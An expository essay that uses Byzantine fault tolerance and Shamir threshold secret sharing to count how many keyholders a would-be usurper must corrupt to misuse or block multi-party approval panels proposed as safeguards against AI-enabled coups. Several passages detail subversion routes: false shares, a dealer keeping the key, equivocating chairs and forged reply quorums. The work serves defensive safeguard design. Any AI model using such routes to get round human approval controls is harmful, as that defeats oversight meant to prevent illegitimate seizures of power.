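# Byzantine fault tolerance and threshold cryptography as models of keyholders who can be corrupted

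## What is a corruptible keyholder?

Byzantine fault tolerance and threshold cryptography are theories of how a group can keep working properly after some of its members turn against it. Byzantine fault tolerance comes from distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate by sending one another messages. Threshold cryptography deals with secrets that no single holder can use. Both were developed for machines and keys, but many of their results give the maximum number of bad members a system can tolerate. That number is also useful wherever a group of people guards something.

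Some proposed safeguards against using AI to seize power allow an action only when several people approve it. A practical question is how many of those people someone would have to win over. Here, a *keyholder* is a person or machine whose approval, or whose piece of a divided key, counts toward permitting an action. The *usurper* is the person or small group trying to get past the safeguard to seize power. A *recruit* is a keyholder, or anyone else with the needed access, who knowingly helps the usurper.

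### The people a coup has needed

The reason for counting how many people a usurper must recruit comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out policies and a workforce to keep the economy going, and that any of them can refuse. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where the country could not function well under military rule unless the rest of society was willing to "play ball". Coups have succeeded without everyone's support, using a few battalions that kept other forces from stepping in, but even a few battalions include a great many people who all have to go along.

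Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could remove this need for other people's help if it surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and could control robots as well as computers. A head of state could replace soldiers with machines loyal to him alone. An executive at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later buys, or a few insiders could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. At the extreme, nobody else would have to help. The historical half of the argument is firmer than this forecast, which depends on capabilities that, as Forethought acknowledges, were far beyond those of April 2025. Two of the three routes also require governments or armies to deploy the systems widely.

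If people's cooperation is no longer naturally necessary, one response is to design systems that require it. Forethought tentatively suggests that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons should take effect only after several people approve them, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court able to veto. It also suggests that AI companies require permission from more than one person before anyone can use a version of a model without the usual training and monitoring against harmful requests. These protections have to hold against the most senior insiders, because Forethought worries most about those people. Machines can be keyholders too, if their makers train them to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately,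 even at Anthropic's own request. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes this passage.

An approval rule sets a definite number of people who must cooperate in a coup, where before there was no fixed number. That number can be uncomfortably small. Suppose any four members of a seven-person panel can give orders to an automated force. A coup that once took battalions now takes four people. That is much safer than control by one person, but much less safe than an army of humans who can each refuse. The count also applies only to definite actions that need approval. Qureshi reports Hadshar's view that power could concentrate without a coup, through changes no panel votes on, while elections and strikes continue but no longer have much effect.

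### Computers that lie and keys in pieces

The panel of seven is the running example. Parts of both theories apply to it, though neither was originally about people who might stage a coup.

Byzantine fault tolerance began as a way to handle faulty hardware. A computer that guides a missile defence system cannot stop whenever a chip fails, so its builders install several processors that compute the same result and take a majority vote. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, studied failures that voting alone does not fix, in which a broken component gives different information to different parts of the system. If a faulty radar reports a missile to one processor and an empty sky to another, two healthy processors will reach opposite conclusions. To explain the problem, they told a story about generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by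 messenger and must agree on one plan, although some of them are traitors. The theory is about procedures that bring all the loyal generals to the same plan whatever the traitors do.

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that one faulty processor can defeat any traditional three-processor method by sending inconsistent messages. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could cope with one faulty one. The idea that two honest members of a panel can always outvote one crook sounds just as obvious, which is one good reason to take the proofs seriously when thinking about panels of people.

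Threshold cryptography, by contrast, began with the problem of where to keep a key. A company that locks its only copy in a safe loses the key if the safe burns, but extra copies give a thief more places to look. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, solved this by dividing the key into *shares*, so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild the key and any smaller group learns nothing about it. He thought the method ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate. One of his examples is a company whose cheques need the shares of three executives. A dishonest executive who wants to forge a cheque must find at least two accomplices, so the recruit count is two. It isn't three because the forger already holds a share, which matters a good deal when the most likely usurper is senior enough to sit on the panel.

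For people, too, a divided key controls whether a group can act, while a Byzantine protocol controls whether its members reach the same decision. Our panel might need one or both. It might hold a divided key that unlocks a restricted AI model, or it might have a bad connection and liars among its members and still have to settle which of two orders it gave.

### What "corrupted" means

Writers in both fields call any participant a party. An *honest* party follows the procedure. In the formal models, the *adversary* is a single attacker who completely controls all the *corrupted* parties. A corrupted party may lie, keep silent, tell one party yes and another no, or follow every rule until breaking one does the most damage. Lamport and his co-authors, who call corrupted parties traitors, write that they "may do anything they wish". The models also assume that corrupted parties share everything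 they learn and never turn on one another or back out.

Both models treat a corrupted party the same way regardless of how it became corrupted. Shamir lists computer penetration, betrayal and human error as ways for a key to leak, and his scheme protects equally against each. Lamport and colleagues count a "perfectly good processor" as faulty if its human operator wants to disrupt the system.

Suppose that on the panel of seven, one keyholder has taken a bribe, an intruder can send approvals from a second one's laptop, a third is acting under threats to her family, and a fourth's device has a fault that sends out approvals at random. In the formal sense all four are corrupted, and since four members are enough to act, the panel has failed. Yet only two of the four are recruits, because the owners of the laptop and the faulty device don't know that anything is wrong. The number of corrupted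 keyholders can therefore differ from the number of people a usurper must persuade. The mathematical threshold applies to corrupted keyholders, so finding how many people must be persuaded also requires working out which approvals the usurper could get without anyone's consent.

The usurper does not control the faulty fourth device, but the model treats it as though he did, because a random fault might happen to do exactly what he would like. This pessimism is deliberate. A designer who assumes that a bad keyholder will only ever abstain may be wrong, and allowing for any behaviour removes that risk. It also requires a larger system. In the comparison in Powell's *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (2004), a system that has to survive two failures needs three units if failed units merely stop, and seven if they may do anything.

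The definition of "honest" also requires little. An honest general follows the procedure but need not be wise or well informed. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method can only ensure that all the processors use the same value. Seven honest keyholders could likewise all agree on something false.

### The part that mathematics proves and the part it assumes

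The panel has *n* keyholders, and *t* of them must approve any action. Here *n* is seven and *t* is four. The system is designed to withstand up to *f* corrupted keyholders. If the danger is that corrupted keyholders will use the key without permission, *f* is three, because three keyholders are one approval short.

The value of *f* depends on the task as well as on the people. If the same seven keyholders must reach agreement by passing messages that a liar can alter, they can withstand only two corrupted members, the figure in Powell's comparison. Raising *t* from four approvals to five would force a usurper to win over five people to act, but it would also let three stubborn or corrupted members block the panel. Shamir saw this trade-off and left the group to choose how large a majority can act and how large a minority can block.

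A guarantee in either field has two parts. One is a theorem that the system behaves as promised *if* at most *f* of the parties are corrupted. The other is the *corruption bound*, the assumption that at most *f* of them really are. Lamport and colleagues prove that their basic method brings the loyal generals to agreement when there are "at most m traitors" and enough generals in all. The proof covers anything the traitors might do, but it gives no reason to think that a given army has only m traitors. For the panel, the theorem means that three bad members cannot produce four approvals. The bound is the assumption that at most three of the seven members are bad, and any support for it has to come from knowing something about them, such as their debts, fears and ambitions and how well they protect their passwords.

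A divided key loses its protection all at once when the number of corrupted keyholders exceeds the bound, which makes exceeding it more serious than if the protection weakened gradually. If recovering the key takes four shares, someone who holds three knows no more about it than someone who holds none, and someone who holds four has the whole key. A panel can therefore look secure, and be secure according to the theorem, when replacing one honest member with a corrupt one would be enough to expose the key.

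In 1992, David Powell, a researcher at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, introduced the term *assumption coverage* for the probability that an assumption behind a proof holds in the real system. Powell points out that this probability limits how dependable the system can be. Suppose that the panel's procedures are flawless but there is a 5% chance that more than three of its members are corrupted. Then, however good the cryptography is, nobody can put the panel's reliability above 95% without counting on the luck that corrupted members never use their power.

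For hardware, engineers can estimate the coverage. Powell's worked example calculates the chance that too many units will fail during a ten-hour mission if each unit fails about once in five years. He also finds that a more cautious design is not always more dependable, because surviving arbitrary failures takes more units and each added unit can also fail. The same worry applies to panels, because a bigger panel has more members a usurper can try to corrupt.

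Most of the rest of the calculation has no counterpart for people. Nobody has a yearly failure rate for keyholders, and people are not corrupted at random. Chips fail without anyone intending it, but a usurper can look for a vulnerable keyholder, such as one with a gambling debt, and try someone else if she refuses. Powell's units also fail independently, while seven people who report to the same boss may not.

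Worst of all, a usurper may have some say over who the keyholders are. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it recommends, though it expects some, such as contract terms between governments and AI companies, to be hard for one side to remove alone. A leader who can't abolish the panel might still be able to appoint its members. If he fills four of the seven seats with people who would do whatever he asked, the theorem is still true but guarantees nothing, because the panel has more corrupt keyholders from the first day than the theorem allows.

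## How many keyholders must an attacker win over to use a threshold key?

A written rule that four of seven people must approve an action works only while somebody enforces it. If a key is divided so that using it takes four of seven shares, no enforcer is needed, because three people can't open the lock with their shares. Shamir began with a textbook puzzle about getting this effect from ordinary padlocks. Eleven scientists want to keep documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Every possible group of five needs a lock that nobody in the group can open and everybody outside it can. That takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, whereas Shamir's scheme gives each person a single number.

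### Dividing a secret

It takes two points to determine a straight line and three to determine a parabola. A secret can therefore be the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder gets a different point on the parabola. Any three keyholders can then recover the secret, but two can't.

Suppose that the secret is 11 and that any three of five keyholders should be able to recover it, an arrangement that cryptographers call 3-of-5. Whoever creates the shares picks two random numbers, here 4 and 3, and writes the curve (whose name, f(x), has nothing to do with *f*, the number of corrupted parties):

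f(x) = 11 + 4x + 3x²

At x = 0 this gives the secret. Keyholder 1 receives f(1), keyholder 2 receives f(2), and so on. All the arithmetic is *modulo 17*, which means that each result is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 17.

| Keyholder | 11 + 4x + 3x² | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 2 | 31 | 14 |
| 3 | 50 | 16 |
| 4 | 75 | 7 |
| 5 | 106 | 4 |

Any three keyholders can now find the parabola by solving three equations. Lagrange interpolation is a shortcut that gives the secret directly as a weighted sum of their shares. The weights depend only on which keyholders take part. For keyholders 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 3, −3 and 1. Their sum is 3×1 − 3×14 + 16 = −23, and adding 17 twice gives 11. For keyholders 3, 4 and 5, the weights are 10, −15 and 6, so the sum is 160 − 105 + 24 = 79, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. The other eight trios get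 the same answer.

Taking remainders protects the secret. Without them, keyholder 2 would hold 31 and learn that the secret is odd, because at x = 2 the terms 4x and 3x² are even whatever whole numbers replace 4 and 3. Shamir requires the modulus to be prime, so that division always works, and larger than both the secret and the number of shares.

### Why two shares are worth nothing

Suppose keyholders 1 and 2 conspire. They know the weights, so they can work out that the secret is 3×1 − 3×14 plus keyholder 3's share, which is that share minus 5, modulo 17. They can't work out any more than this, because the secret is 0 if keyholder 3 holds 5, 1 if he holds 6, and so on through all seventeen possibilities.

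Shamir's proof shows the same for any number of shares. For each candidate secret, exactly one parabola passes through the two points the conspirators know. The curve 12x + 6x² fits their shares and would make the secret 0, while 1 + 2x + 15x² also fits and would make it 1. Because the creator of the shares chose the two coefficients at random, each of the seventeen curves is equally likely. The choice must be truly random and allow zero. The only curve that fits a secret of 5 is the straight line 5 + 13x, so if the creator never used a zero coefficient, the conspirators could rule out 5.

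With Shamir's shares, conspirators who are one share short of the threshold cannot make up for it with any amount of computing. If a twelve-digit combination were instead cut into three pieces of four digits, two conspirators would hold eight digits and could use a computer to try all ten thousand possibilities for the other four.

### Using the key and blocking it

A usurper may want to use a key or to stop others from using it. If the panel's key authorises a dangerous order, he wants to use it. If shutting down an automated force he already commands requires the panel's signature, he only needs to keep the panel from signing.

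A usurper needs *t* of the *n* shares to use the key. To block its use, he must get enough keyholders to refuse that fewer than *t* remain, which takes at least *n* − *t* + 1 refusals. A usurper who holds a share himself, like Shamir's dishonest executive, needs one fewer recruit in either case.

| Rule | Corrupted keyholders needed to use the key | Corrupted keyholders needed to block it | Most the rule withstands on both counts |
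|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The number of keyholders needed to use the key and the number needed to block its use always add up to *n* + 1, so raising the panel's threshold from four to five makes the key easier to block. Both numbers can rise only if people are added. To withstand *f* corrupted keyholders, the threshold must be at least *f* + 1, or they could use the key on their own. The *n* − *f* honest keyholders must also be enough to reach the threshold without them. Together these conditions require *n* − *f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1. Withstanding three corrupted keyholders therefore takes seven people and a threshold of four.

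The same two limits apply to electronic voting. In *Collusion-Resistant Worker Set Selection for Transparent and Verifiable Voting*, Bettinger, Barbero and Hasan (2022) consider a referendum in which each voter divides a vote among *n* counters. If *t* counters collude, they can read the votes, and if more than *n* − *t* do nothing, there is no result.

In practice, *n* is the number of shares that still exist, which may be larger than the number of people on the panel. Shamir notes that a departing executive's share is gone only when she has made it inaccessible even to herself. If two retired members of our panel kept their shares, the usurper can look for the four he needs among nine people, unless the panel has since refreshed its shares by replacing them with new ones that don't combine with the old.

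The formula *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1 also assumes that a keyholder who wants to obstruct will stay away, but she might instead submit a false share. Suppose keyholders 1, 2 and 3 meet for a legitimate purpose and keyholder 3 submits 15 rather than 16. The calculation gives 10, which doesn't look wrong. The other two leave with a useless number, but keyholder 3 knows her share was one too low, so she adds 1 to the result and is the only one with the secret. She can do this without accomplices if two honest keyholders show her their shares.

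If two of the five shares were false, pooling all five wouldn't identify the true secret, because a parabola passes through any three points and so every trio produces some plausible secret. Seven keyholders with a threshold of three would be enough. Five honest shares would lie on the true parabola, and any other parabola could pass through at most four shares, two honest and two false. This takes 3*f* + 1 keyholders instead of the 2*f* + 1 in the simple count. Designers can return to the smaller number by publishing data that lets anyone check a share, a technique called verifiable secret sharing.

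### An election that nobody could count

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elected three directors and four officers using Helios, an online voting system that keeps ballots encrypted. The three members of its election committee served as trustees, each holding part of the key material. Decrypting the result took all three, so the blocking count was one. After the vote closed, one trustee turned out to have permanently lost his private key. The other two had uploaded their decryption shares, which were useless without his.

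In its statement of 21 November, IACR (2025) called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". It declared the election void and began a new one that would run until 20 December, with a 2-of-3 threshold and a written procedure for the trustees. One trustee resigned and the society named a replacement.

Nobody in this story wanted to stop the count, but losing a share has the same effect as withholding it. An attacker could have stopped the count by stealing a laptop that held a share, without recruiting any keyholder. The society could ask its members to vote again, but a panel that loses the only key to an encrypted archive has no similar way to recover the contents.

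IACR had explained that the old rule prevented any two trustees from colluding to read votes or determine the outcome, but under the new rule any two can open the ballots. Readers noticed this in the comments on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, and one of them recommended 3-of-5. By the counts above he was right, because opening the ballots would again take three people and the election would survive two lost keys, though IACR would have to find two more trustees.

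### Never putting the key together

All these counts apply only while the key is in pieces. In Shamir's cheque example, three executives insert their cards into a device that rebuilds the company's signing key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy. Shamir points out that nobody has to protect the device from inspection, because it holds no secrets between cheques. The company must still protect it from alteration, because a technician who makes it keep a copy has the whole key as soon as three honest executives sign an ordinary cheque. He can then sign anything without the executives until the company changes its key. For our panel, the equivalent person might be whoever administers the computer on which the members combine their shares.

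Threshold signing and threshold decryption close this gap. Each keyholder signs or decrypts with her own share, and the keyholders combine the results. ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), the programme entry for a conference talk, describes operations such as signing and decrypting "without ever reconstructing the keys".

The five shares of 11 show how this can work. In ElGamal encryption, a standard public-key method, each encrypted message comes with an extra number, and the reader unlocks the message by raising that number to the power of the secret key, modulo a large prime. Suppose the extra number is 64 and the prime is 103. The number 64 suits the example because its seventeenth power leaves a remainder of 1, which makes the exponents behave like remainders modulo 17. Someone with the whole key would calculate 64¹¹ modulo 103, which is 14, and use that to unlock the message.

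Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 can get to 14 without anyone knowing 11. Each raises 64 to the power of her own share:

- keyholder 1 gets 64¹ = 64
- keyholder 2 gets 64¹⁴ = 23
- keyholder 3 gets 64¹⁶ = 66

They send in these results and keep their shares. Multiplying powers of the same number adds the exponents, so the weights from before, 3, −3 and 1, become the exponents: 64³ × 23⁻³ × 66 leaves 14. Nobody has learned the key. The next message will come with a different number, so the 14 won't help to read it, and the usurper will have to go back to three keyholders.

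With numbers this small, anyone could work out from 23 that keyholder 2's share is 14. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this on existing computers. This protection is weaker than that of Shamir's shares on their own, which hold even against unlimited computing power. An attacker with a powerful enough quantum computer could calculate an ElGamal key from the public information, without any keyholder's help. Partly for this reason, some designers are now building threshold versions of signature methods meant to resist quantum computers.

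Signing works similarly. Each keyholder produces a partial signature on a particular order, and enough partial signatures combine into a complete one. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit such systems for public analysis. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) ask that the results be interchangeable with those of ordinary, undivided keys. NIST (2026) lists sixty preview submissions over three rounds, including a threshold signature scheme called FROST and several threshold versions of ML-DSA, its quantum-resistant signature standard. NIST had not yet set deadlines for the full submissions.

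For the panel, a key that signs each order is a better safeguard than one that unlocks a file, because every new order needs four new partial signatures. If the key decrypts a restricted AI model, the requirement of four keyholders protects the model only until the first decryption. After that, anyone who can copy the unlocked file needs nobody's approval, even though the key never existed in one place.

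### The person who makes the shares

Because a threshold signature is interchangeable with an ordinary one, a weapon or data centre that checks signatures can accept the panel's orders without modification, but it can't tell whether four people produced a signature or one person did with a complete copy of the key. The requirement for four people therefore holds only if no complete copy exists.

In Shamir's scheme, one party knows the whole secret at the start. This party, called the *dealer*, chose 11, 4 and 3 and calculated the five shares. A dealer who keeps a note of the secret can use the key alone, whatever the threshold. A dealer who hands out shares that don't lie on one parabola can also block the key alone, and the keyholders may not find out until they first need it. An attacker who is the dealer, or can read the dealer's computer, therefore doesn't need to win over any keyholders.

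Verifiable secret sharing lets keyholders detect bad shares. The dealer raises 64 to each of the three numbers in the formula, modulo 103, and publishes the results, 14, 61 and 9. Keyholder 3 raises 64 to her share, modulo 103, and gets 66. She then checks that 14 × 61³ × 9⁹ is also 66 modulo 103. It is, so her share lies on the curve to which the dealer has publicly committed. This kind of check cannot show that the dealer has forgotten the secret.

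*Distributed key generation* removes the need to trust anyone's forgetting. Several keyholders each act as dealer for a random secret of their own, and the real key is the sum of these secrets, which nobody ever calculates. Suppose that three of our five keyholders, Ann, Ben and Cara, choose these curves:

- Ann: 6 + x + x²
- Ben: 9 + 12x
- Cara: 13 + 8x + 2x²

Ann, Ben and Cara each send every keyholder a point on their own curve. Keyholder 1 receives 8 from Ann, 4 from Ben and 6 from Cara, which add up to 18, or 1 modulo 17. This is the share she had before, because the three curves add up to 11 + 4x + 3x² modulo 17. The key is 11 again, but this time no one has seen it. If Ann and Ben conspire, they know that their own secrets add up to 15, but Cara's could still be anything, because they hold only two points on her curve. So it still takes three people to find the key.

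Helios already avoids a dealer because each trustee generates their own key pair, as heise online's *WTF* explains. This protected the IACR ballots from a dishonest dealer but did not help with the lost key. Even without a dealer, the number of keyholders needed to use or block a key depends on *n* and *t*.

NIST's call includes distributed key generation, but Brandão and Peralta also allow for a key that "is or becomes" secret-shared, and a key that becomes shared existed whole before it was divided. Suppose a company has used one signing key for years and now divides it among seven executives. Anyone who copied the key in those years can still sign alone, so the company would have to generate a new key jointly and make its machines reject the old one. Even with joint generation, a single administrator who installs the software on everyone's computer can effectively be a dealer.

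Joint generation also does not protect against a usurper who appoints the keyholders. For referendums, Bettinger and colleagues propose choosing vote counters by a random draw that everyone can verify, instead of letting the organiser pick them.

Distributed key generation also needs the keyholders to agree on whose contributions to include. If Ben sends out faulty points, all the others must leave his curve out of the sum. If he convinces keyholders 1 and 2 that his contribution counts, and keyholders 3, 4 and 5 that he has withdrawn it, the two groups will hold shares of different keys.

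## How many must an attacker win over to subvert a Byzantine agreement?

In the last example, Ben told two keyholders one thing and three another. Pease and colleagues studied this kind of lie in 1980, asking how a group whose members can only send one another messages can agree on what each member said. Two years later, Lamport and colleagues reduced the question to a single order in their story about generals. A commanding general sends "attack" or "retreat" to his lieutenants, who then compare what they heard. A solution has to meet two conditions: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. Without the second condition, the lieutenants could agree by always retreating.

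### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

Ben commands two lieutenants, Ann and Cara. He tells Ann to attack. She checks with Cara, who says Ben told her to retreat. Either Ben or Cara is lying, and Ann can't tell which. If Cara is lying, Ben is loyal and Ann must attack. Ann hears the same words if Ben is lying, so she attacks in that case too.

Cara can reason the same way. If Ben tells her to retreat and Ann reports that he said "attack", Cara has to retreat in case Ben is loyal and Ann is lying. So if Ben is a traitor who tells Ann to attack and Cara to retreat, Ann attacks alone.

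Pease and colleagues proved that no procedure works for three members, even if they exchange messages forever, because the liar can keep both stories consistent. Lamport and colleagues showed that three generals with a traitor among them can't even guarantee that the loyal ones attack within ten minutes of each other. They also warn readers to distrust informal arguments like the one about Ann and Cara, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and they rely on the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof.

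Adding a fourth general, Dan, solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others what order Ben, the commander, gave, and then follows the majority of the three reports they have. If Cara lies, Ann and Dan each still have two true reports of Ben's order. If Ben is the liar, the three lieutenants are all loyal, so they end up with the same three reports and reach the same decision. If the three reports all differ, they retreat, as they agreed beforehand.

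For larger groups, the proof reuses the result for three. Imagine that somebody had a method by which six generals could withstand two traitors. Ann, Ben and Cara could use it themselves, with each of them playing two of the six parts. A traitor among them would control only two parts, which the method withstands, so the three of them would have a way to cope with one traitor. There is no such way, so there is no method for six. The same argument rules out any group in which a third or more of the members are traitors. Withstanding *f* traitors therefore takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals:

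*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Pease and colleagues also gave a procedure that works with exactly that many, so the panel of seven can withstand at most two corrupted members. But withstanding two takes three rounds of messages, with up to 120 messages in the last round for a single order.

### Signed orders and slow messengers

Ben got away with lying because Ann couldn't check what Cara said about him. Suppose that generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature. Cara can no longer invent an order from Ben. If Ben signs "attack" for Ann and "retreat" for Cara, Ann and Cara show each other their orders and apply the same rule, such as retreating if the orders differ. They also know that Ben is the traitor, because only he could have signed both.

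With signatures, the method of Lamport and colleagues works for any number *f* of traitors. Each lieutenant who receives a new order signs it and passes it on, for *f* + 1 rounds. A traitor's best hope is to show an order to one loyal general in the last round, when it's too late to tell the others. But an order that arrives in the last round carries *f* + 1 signatures, and at most *f* of those belong to traitors, so at least one loyal general signed it earlier and has already sent it to everybody.

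A panel that decides by majority still needs more honest members than liars, even if its members agree on who voted for what. In his note on the paper by Pease and colleagues, Lamport accordingly says that 2*f* + 1 processors are enough when they use digital signatures. A panel of seven could then withstand three corrupted members, as many as the divided key can.

The improvement depends on messages arriving on time. Ann has to know when she has seen the last order, so the generals need a known limit on how long a message can take, and clocks that roughly agree. If Cara's copy of the "retreat" order arrives an hour after the limit, Ann will already have attacked.

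Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, asked what happens when nobody can rely on such a limit. In one of their models, messages may be late or lost until some moment that nobody can identify in advance, and arrive promptly after that. They require two things of a protocol. *Safety* means that no two honest members ever accept contradictory decisions, however slow the messages are. *Liveness* (which they call termination) means that the honest members eventually decide once messages start arriving on time.

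In this setting, signatures don't raise the number of corrupted members a group can withstand. To see why, suppose a panel of six is meant to withstand two corrupted members, and two members each are in London, Paris and Rome.

- Rome goes silent, and the members in London and Paris all favour approving an order. They can't wait for Rome, which may never answer, so they approve it.
- London goes silent, and the members in Paris and Rome all favour rejecting the order. They can't wait for London, so they reject it.
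- Nobody is out of action, but the line between London and Rome is very slow and the Paris members are corrupt. London favours approval and Rome favours rejection. The Paris members talk to London as if they favoured approval and to Rome as if they favoured rejection.

When the Paris members are corrupt, the London members see what they would see if Rome had gone silent, so they approve, while the Rome members see what they would see if London had gone silent, so they reject. The panel has now made contradictory decisions without anyone forging anything. The Paris members signed votes for both decisions, but the other members discover this only when they compare signatures, after they have decided.

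With unpredictable delays, a panel again needs 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* bad ones, with or without signatures. Dwork and colleagues found that 2*f* + 1 is still enough if the bad members can only fall silent. A panel of people is more like the case with unpredictable delays than the one where messages arrive on time. Members sleep, travel and lose their phones, and a usurper can time his attack for when they are out of reach or cut the line between London and Rome.

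### Seven members and a quorum of five

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a protocol for networks like this. It runs the same service on several computers so that the service survives the corruption of some of them. A test file system built with the protocol ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one with no extra copies.

The protocol depends on how many replies a member waits for. On a panel of seven that withstands two corrupted members, a member can wait for at most five replies, because the two corrupted members may never respond. But the two missing replies may instead come from honest members who are slow, in which case two of the five received could be false. The three honest replies would still outnumber them. On a panel of six, a member could wait for only four replies, and if two were false, the honest replies would no longer be a majority.

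The number of votes that makes a decision final is the *quorum*, here five. Castro and Liskov describe computers, one of which acts as the "primary" and puts requests in order. On the panel, this would be a chair, and an order would go through like this:

1. Someone with the right to make requests sends the chair a signed order. The chair gives it the next number, say 12, and sends it to everyone.
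2. Each member who receives it tells all the others, "the chair sent me this as order 12". She refuses if the chair has already sent her a different order 12.
3. When a member sees that five people, including herself and the chair, stand behind the same order 12, she announces this to the others.
4. When she has five such announcements, again counting her own, she treats the order as final and carries it out after orders 1 to 11.

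Now suppose a corrupt chair sends out two versions of order 12. Each version needs five supporters from the panel of seven, so for both to pass, at least three members must support both. At most two members are corrupt, so at least one of those three would be honest, and honest members don't support two versions. Pease and colleagues had already used this kind of overlap in a 1980 proof, where any two sets with more than (*n* + *f*)/2 members have more than *f* members in common.

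Steps 3 and 4 protect the decision if the chair has to be replaced. Without them, Cara might see five supporters and carry out order 12 just before the chair vanishes. If nobody else knew that the order had enough support, a new chair might give its number to a different order. With these steps, Cara acts only after five members have announced that they saw enough support, and at least three of the five are honest. A new chair must collect reports from five members before proposing anything. Only four members are outside that honest group of three, so at least one of the five reports will mention order 12.

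Quorums need a large overlap only because members may lie. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov 2010) describes an older protocol, developed by Liskov and Brian Oki, that uses five machines and a quorum of three to withstand two crashes. Any two quorums share at least one machine, which is enough if machines never contradict themselves.

### Three ways to subvert the panel

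An attacker might want a panel to do nothing, to decide two contradictory things, or to pass an order that every honest member opposes. Each goal requires corrupting a different number of members.

If a panel of seven has a quorum of five, an attacker can halt it by corrupting three members, just as he could block a divided key by corrupting enough of its holders. To get contradictory decisions, he must corrupt everyone in the overlap between two quorums, which can be as few as three members. To pass an order without any honest votes, he must corrupt a full quorum of five.

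For any panel of *n* members with a quorum of *q*, the three numbers are *n* − *q* + 1, 2*q* − *n* and *q*. With seven members they are:

| Votes needed | Corrupted members needed to halt the panel | Corrupted members needed for contradictory decisions | Corrupted members needed to pass an order alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Five is the only quorum at which two corrupted members can neither halt the panel nor make it contradict itself. As with a divided key, an attacker who already sits on the panel needs to recruit one fewer member.

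The first row shows how a divided key can be used to sign contradictory orders. If any four of seven keyholders can sign an order, one corrupt keyholder can join three honest colleagues in signing one order, then join the other three in signing its opposite. The cryptography has still worked as designed, because each signature required four shares. A panel that wants consistent orders therefore needs either a threshold of five or a way for members to see everything the others sign.

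Each decision needs five votes, so three corrupted members can produce contradictory decisions only if two honest members support each one. The corrupted members must also keep the two honest pairs from talking to each other. Seven people who have one another's phone numbers might discover the trick within minutes, but that is too late if machines carry out orders within seconds. An attacker could use the trick to hide a revocation. If the panel has withdrawn his authority, his three corrupted members could still approve his next routine request with the votes of two honest members who haven't heard about the withdrawal.

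The panel can also halt when no member has been corrupted, as the IACR's vote count did. Castro and Liskov's protocol assumes that the attacker can delay honest members, but not forever. If he could delay them forever, the panel would never decide anything, though it still wouldn't make conflicting decisions.

An outsider who only asks what the panel decided is easier to fool than the panel itself. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, the client who made a request accepts a result once *f* + 1 members report it, because at least one of them must be honest. For our panel, *f* + 1 is three, so three corrupted members can report an order that the panel never passed. If a data centre or weapon obeyed three matching replies, a usurper would need to corrupt only three members instead of five. He would need five again if the machine itself checked for five signatures on the order.

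### Counting administrators

In *The Eternity Service* (1996), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, used the Byzantine bound to count human conspirators, three years before Castro and Liskov's paper. He worried that courts and governments could make electronic documents disappear. Nobody could gather up every printed copy of a banned book, but a wealthy litigant could raid the few servers that held a file. Anderson proposed a worldwide storage service from which nobody could delete a file, including the person who uploaded it. He wanted it to resist attackers prepared to use "bribery, intimidation, kidnapping and murder".

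With seven copies of a file, Anderson wrote, the service could still recover everything after a conspiracy of any two bad system administrators or the accidental destruction of four systems. It can tolerate more destroyed systems than corrupt administrators because a destroyed system can't supply a forged file. If an accident destroys four copies and the remaining three match, at least one must come from an honest administrator as long as no more than two are corrupt, so the file is genuine. If only one copy survived, it might be a corrupt administrator's forgery. Anderson noted that a single true copy would be enough if the system signed every file with its own key, but then the designers would have to protect that key.

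Anderson wanted no identifiable group of people to be able to delete any identifiable file, so that threatening them would be pointless and the files' survival wouldn't depend on administrators being brave. He also suggested what he called a perjury trap, in which an administrator must swear that he is acting freely before deleting anything. A court that ordered a deletion would then be ordering him to lie under oath.

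Two of the problems with his design also apply to panels. One is ownership. Anderson foresaw that a rich opponent might buy up servers, and he saw no good way to certify the owners, because the certifying body could also be bought or coerced. The bound of two applies to copies, so it applies to people only if each copy has a different administrator. For this reason, Castro and Liskov say that each machine should have its own administrator and password. If one person ran three of the seven machines, a usurper would need to recruit only that person to halt the service.

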